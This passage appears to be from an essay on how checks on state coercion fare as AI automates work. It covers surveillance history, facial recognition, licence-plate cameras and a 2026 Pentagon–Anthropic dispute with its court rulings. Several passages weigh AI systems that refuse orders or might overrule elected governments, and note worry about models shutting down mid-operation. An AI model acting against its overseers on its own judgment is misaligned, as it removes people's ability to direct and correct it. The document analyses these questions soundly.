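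In a democracy the objection is weaker. Officials who wanted a lawless model would need money, chips and engineers for months, and any of the engineers might tell a journalist or a member of parliament. Built-in refusal would then work mainly by delaying the officials, which would give courts and legislatures time to act. A government in a close race would also be at a disadvantage if its obedient model was worse than the ones it could buy. These protections would weaken if AI took over AI research, because a handful of officials could then produce the new model without telling anyone.

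Even an AI system that followed the law perfectly would permit a great deal of coercion. The Senate ratified the Cherokee removal treaty by a single vote, so a law-following army would have marched the Cherokee west. What the law requires can also be unclear. Party leaders gave Xu his order orally, although China's constitution had made the army part of the state. Xu suggested that the legislature, the National People's Congress, might have a role in the decision, and the prosecution treated this as insubordination. An AI commander would have had only hours to decide who was right.

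Asking AI to follow its conscience instead would cover more cases, but a machine that overruled an elected government whenever it disagreed would also be dangerous. It would be safer to build AI that can decline an order, as Xu did, but cannot act against the people who gave it.

The table sets out how each limit would fare if AI and robots did most of the work, including that of soldiers and police.

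| Limit | Does it need human labour? | A case where it held | A case where it failed | Under automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by soldiers and police | Yes | Leipzig, 1989 | Beijing, 1989 | Weakens, probably long before automation is complete |
| Mass protest | Partly, for strikes and defections | Sudan, 2019 | Bahrain, 2011 | Weakens, but less where protesters can also vote |
| Ignorance of the economy | Mostly, because workers have the knowledge | Tanzania, 1970s, though only after the damage | China, 1958–62 | Weakens |
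| Ignorance of what people think | No | East Germany, 1989 | Chinese cities where police find organisers early | Partly holds |
| Exit by skilled people | Yes | East Germany, 1989 | Venezuela since 2014 | Weakens as a threat, and as an escape if other countries close their borders |
| Exit by capital | No | None examined here | None examined here | Holds if private owners control the AI |
| Refusal built into AI | No | No real test yet | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023, in an experiment | Strengthens in democracies, does little in dictatorships |

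## How are democracies using AI on their own citizens, and who has stopped them?

Courts and elections depend less on people's labour than strikes and mutinies do, so democracies should keep more of their protections if AI takes over most work. But democracies already have many of the tools dictatorships use. Police in India, Britain and the United States now use AI to pick out faces in crowds or track cars, often with equipment governments first bought for another purpose.

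### Do security powers shrink after a crisis?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew during wars and depressions and shrank only part of the way back afterwards. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Some of the new power remains because new agencies have staff who defend them, and because courts have approved the emergency powers and the public has got used to them. If each crisis adds 50 units of power and the calm that follows removes 30, a government that starts at 100 will reach 160 after three such cycles.

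The repression of 1917–18 fits this pattern. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in 1920 but kept the Espionage Act, which prosecutors used to charge the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden in 2013.

COINTELPRO fits less well. The FBI started this secret programme in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party, which took money from Moscow, and later used it against civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents forged letters to break up marriages and get people fired. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself.

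In March 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers, and the FBI closed COINTELPRO within two months. A Senate committee under Frank Church then investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. Congress set up permanent committees to oversee the agencies, and in 1978 it required the agencies to get a court order before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

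These powers shrank more than a decade before the Cold War ended, and exposure did more to reduce them than any easing of the threat. Cold War rivalry had also been a poor guide to whom to watch. Presidents Johnson and Nixon suspected that foreign governments were behind the anti-war movement. The CIA repeatedly reported that it had found no significant foreign control, but it kept adding names to an index that reached about 300,000.

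After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, including who called whom and for how long. Edward Snowden revealed the details in 2013. The next year a federal privacy board reported that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome. An appeals court ruled the programme illegal in May 2015, and Congress ended it the following month. By 2019 the NSA had stopped using the narrower system that replaced it.

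Higgs's argument is stronger when applied to the government's powers as a whole. A 2008 law known as Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, including messages Americans send to those foreigners. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had searched the collection for people arrested at protests in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress still renewed the law in 2024.

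In 2018 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before taking a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without one. The House voted 219–199 in April 2024 to ban such purchases, but the Senate never took up the bill.

### India's student protests

In May 2026 India cancelled the results of its medical entrance exam after the paper leaked. About 2.2 million students had competed for some 130,000 places. Around the same time, the chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches, and a satirical "Cockroach Janta Party" grew into a protest movement. Tens of thousands of students gathered in June and July at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual site for demonstrations.

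Reporters Inzamam and Kar (2026) write in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* that they saw AI-enabled cameras lining the streets, drones circling overhead, and a permanent tower recording the area day and night. A police van called Ikshana used eight cameras to compare faces with police databases in real time. The police also used tear gas, pellet guns and long bamboo sticks.

How the police used the pictures is less certain. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that officers at a metro station detained students whom they recognised from footage by their bags or masks. This is one witness's account, and officers could have matched the students to the footage by eye. Many campaigners fear that the police will keep a record of everyone who attended and use it against them later. The van's presence shows only that the police could start such a record.

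The Indian government has defended these systems as protection against crime. It paid for Delhi's "Safe City" cameras from a fund for women's safety, and Delhi's police first acquired facial recognition in 2018 to trace missing children. In March 2020 the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that the technology had identified more than 1,100 people involved in riots in the city. He said the software identified people only by their faces, not by their religion or clothes. In 2022 the police told a digital rights group that they counted a similarity score of 80% as a match. That figure alone doesn't show how often they stop the wrong person, because a similarity score is not the probability that a match is correct.

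The students in the exam protests wanted the education minister to resign, and no foreign rival was involved. India's leaders were more likely worried that youth protests had brought down governments in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal since 2022.

### Facial recognition in Britain

Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) includes Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories among its examples of authoritarian uses of facial recognition. British police would dispute the campaign group's description, since they say they are looking for wanted criminals.

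In the leading British case, South Wales Police used facial recognition in 2018 outside an arms fair in Cardiff where a campaigner, Ed Bridges, was protesting. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully, because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. But the court also found the intrusion on Bridges himself proportionate. The police wrote tighter rules and kept using facial recognition.

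London's police reported that in the year to September 2025 they scanned about 3 million faces, received just over 2,000 alerts and made 962 arrests. They counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. By the police's own count, then, more than 99% of the alerts were correct. That is far better than in the examples of the calibration dilemma, because the software was looking for known faces instead of predicting who might become dangerous. Accuracy doesn't remove the problem for protesters, though, because someone may stay away from a demonstration to avoid being correctly identified.

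### Immigration enforcement and licence plates

The American company Flock Safety sells cameras that read the licence plates of passing cars, and by 2025 it had more than 80,000 across the United States. Police in one town can often search cameras in thousands of others. Flock and its customers say that the cameras help find stolen cars and missing people, and that a plate on a public road is not private.

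Each search leaves a record of who made it and why. In 2025 the news site 404 Media obtained some of these records and found more than 4,000 searches that local police had made for immigration enforcement, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock. In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state announced that Flock had broken state law by letting the federal border agency search cameras in Illinois. Flock paused its trials with federal agencies, and several cities, including Austin and Evanston, stopped using the cameras.

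Federal agencies also have tools that city councils cannot ban. ICE officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street by their faces. According to a government document published by 404 Media, people may not refuse a scan, and the government can keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. ICE also asked the tax authority, the IRS, for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. A federal judge blocked the sharing in November 2025 as probably unlawful.

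The government says it needs these tools to find people who are in the country illegally, and many Americans voted for that. Critics fear that it will also use them on its opponents. In January 2026 Tom Homan, the White House's border adviser, said he wanted a database of people arrested for interfering with immigration officers. The Department of Homeland Security denied that it kept any database of "domestic terrorists". These statements are compatible, and neither shows that the government is tracking peaceful protesters.

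### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The American armed forces and the AI company Anthropic disputed in 2026 how far a supplier could limit a government's use of AI. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the military typed into the models.

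In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing essential industries, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

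Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He wrote that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. If he is right, "all lawful uses" would permit a lot of surveillance, because the law was written before this was possible. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was too unreliable to control them, and conceded that they might one day be vital.

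The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. It objected to a company deciding the matter. Emil Michael, its lead negotiator, argued in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, "You have to trust your military ..." He also said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had a fair complaint, since no army would want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation.

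On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month handover. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and formally designated the company a risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

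Threatening to ruin a seller's other business unless it changes its terms fits Nozick's definition of coercion quite well, though simply declining to buy its product is not coercion. The target was a company, and there is no evidence that the Pentagon had used Claude to spy on Americans. The case is still relevant because a supplier's refusal is one of the few new checks that AI might create.

### Where China came into it

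Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for military AI ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services and described adopting AI as a race. It said the armed forces must build on their "lead over our adversaries", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. SecurityWeek reported that Michael came to see Anthropic's limits as an irrational obstacle to building autonomous drone swarms that could compete with China's.

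Anthropic used the same rivalry to defend itself. Amodei wrote of the need to "defeat our autocratic adversaries" and said the company had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Michael's argument about China concerned weapons, and he did not claim that watching Americans would help the United States keep up. But the Pentagon wanted a single rule that removed every limit beyond the law, so arguing for better drones also meant arguing for dropping the ban on domestic surveillance. Rivalry seems more likely to weaken protections in this way than through a deliberate decision to spy on the public.

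### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that it protects the same two limits, plus a third against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud systems, controls the safety software and involves staff with security clearances. It also says the contract refers to surveillance law as it stood at signing, so later changes in the law would not loosen the terms.

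On 2 March, after heavy criticism, the two sides added a clause saying the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", including surveillance that uses purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the system.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the deal in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, but he worries about what AI could do to democracy. Suppose AI agents replaced the staff of the IRS, and the agency's leaders ordered audits of their political enemies. Each agent might be honest and law-abiding but see only one taxpayer's file and have no way of knowing why that person was chosen. A human auditor who reads the news may notice that everyone on the list belongs to the opposition. This is a serious problem for AI that refuses illegal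 orders, because no single order here looks illegal.

Barak thinks OpenAI's safeguards can be imperfect and still work, since mass surveillance would require evading them many thousands of times without detection. Commenters on *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* replied that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis, especially on classified systems where OpenAI may not see the records. One thought even a 50% chance of the company stopping a determined Pentagon was a big stretch. Another pointed out that contractors usually can't cancel a government contract even if the government breaches it. Barak is right that scale makes abuse easier to spot, but only if someone is able to check for it. OpenAI's contract also doesn't cover the FBI or ICE, which do more of the domestic surveillance.

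### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It won one and lost the other.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law that began in 2010 | A supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
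| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it was a response to a refused contract term |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had suspended the sanctions in March, and in August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but it dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", the court wrote. Lin also struck down the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

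The Washington judges deferred much more to the government. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In their view, Anthropic had enough influence over military systems to count as a risk because it shapes each new version of Claude through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

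Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceit and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. Any company that replaced Anthropic would now know it had to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's argument is stronger on surveillance. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that writes "no mass surveillance of Americans" into a contract and keeps to it can count as a national security risk even if it hides nothing. The majority's worry about unreliable systems is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by buying from another supplier.

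Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal against the San Francisco decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). At the start of December 2026 Anthropic was therefore still shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain under one law but not the other.

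### A state can also be too weak

Hegseth's side of the dispute has some support in political theory. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people are free only in a narrow corridor where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that outgrows society becomes despotic, while one that is too weak leaves people at the mercy of gangs, warlords or oppressive local customs.

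Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier apply this to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), and think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. On one side, a government could automate decisions that thousands of officials now make with some discretion. A benefits clerk can overlook a missing form, but software applies whatever rule its owners have set to everybody at once. On the other side, AI could give companies, criminals and private groups abilities that only states used to have. If the government could not stop fraud or cyberattacks, people might turn to private protectors, and those without money would get little protection.

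The second danger can lead to the first. El Salvador had more than 100 murders per 100,000 people in 2015, one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had fallen far by March 2022, when gangs killed dozens of people in one weekend. The government suspended basic rights and has since jailed more than 80,000 people, some with no known link to a gang. Voters re-elected President Nayib Bukele in 2024 with about 85% of the vote. Privacy International also cites El Salvador as an example of authoritarian use of spyware.

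So a democracy with less surveillance isn't necessarily safer. Bullock, Hammond and Krier want governments to adopt AI, with technical safeguards and people who can still overrule it. The corridor idea suggests that neither Hegseth nor Amodei should have had the final say on domestic surveillance in the Pentagon dispute. Congress could have settled the question by deciding whether agencies may buy Americans' data and analyse it with AI.

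### Which checks worked?

Courts and legislatures could act only after somebody told them what was happening. Burglars exposed COINTELPRO, and Snowden broke the law to reveal the phone records programme. Barak worries that AI agents "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order". An agency with a hundred human staff instead of ten thousand would also have far fewer potential whistleblowers. Search logs like Flock's might partly replace them, because software can record every search automatically. But a log helps only if people outside the agency can read it, and reporters would find it much harder to get one from the NSA.

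Courts were most effective at restraining governments that had broken a specific rule. The judge who blocked the sharing of tax records could rely on a privacy statute, and Lin suspended the sanctions on Anthropic within weeks. Courts were less effective when judges had to second-guess a claim about security. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war.

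Congress made the most lasting changes, in 1978 and 2015, but each time many years after the surveillance had begun. It has not banned purchases of personal data, a gap that Anthropic tried to fill by contract. Illinois and the cities that dropped Flock acted within months, but they control only their own cameras, so a driver who leaves Evanston may pass a Flock camera in the next suburb.

Anthropic lost government business by refusing, but the Pentagon still had enough AI because Hegseth had other suppliers who raised no such objections. The refusal did make domestic surveillance a public issue, which probably helped OpenAI get its stronger clause four days later. A company can keep refusing for long only if its competitors also refuse, and the Washington ruling makes refusing riskier for all of them. Anthropic warns in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment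 for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Voters have been the least predictable check. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. Five years later, with many residents worried about crime, its voters approved a measure that let the police use more drones and cameras, and try new surveillance tools for a year before needing approval from the city's elected supervisors.
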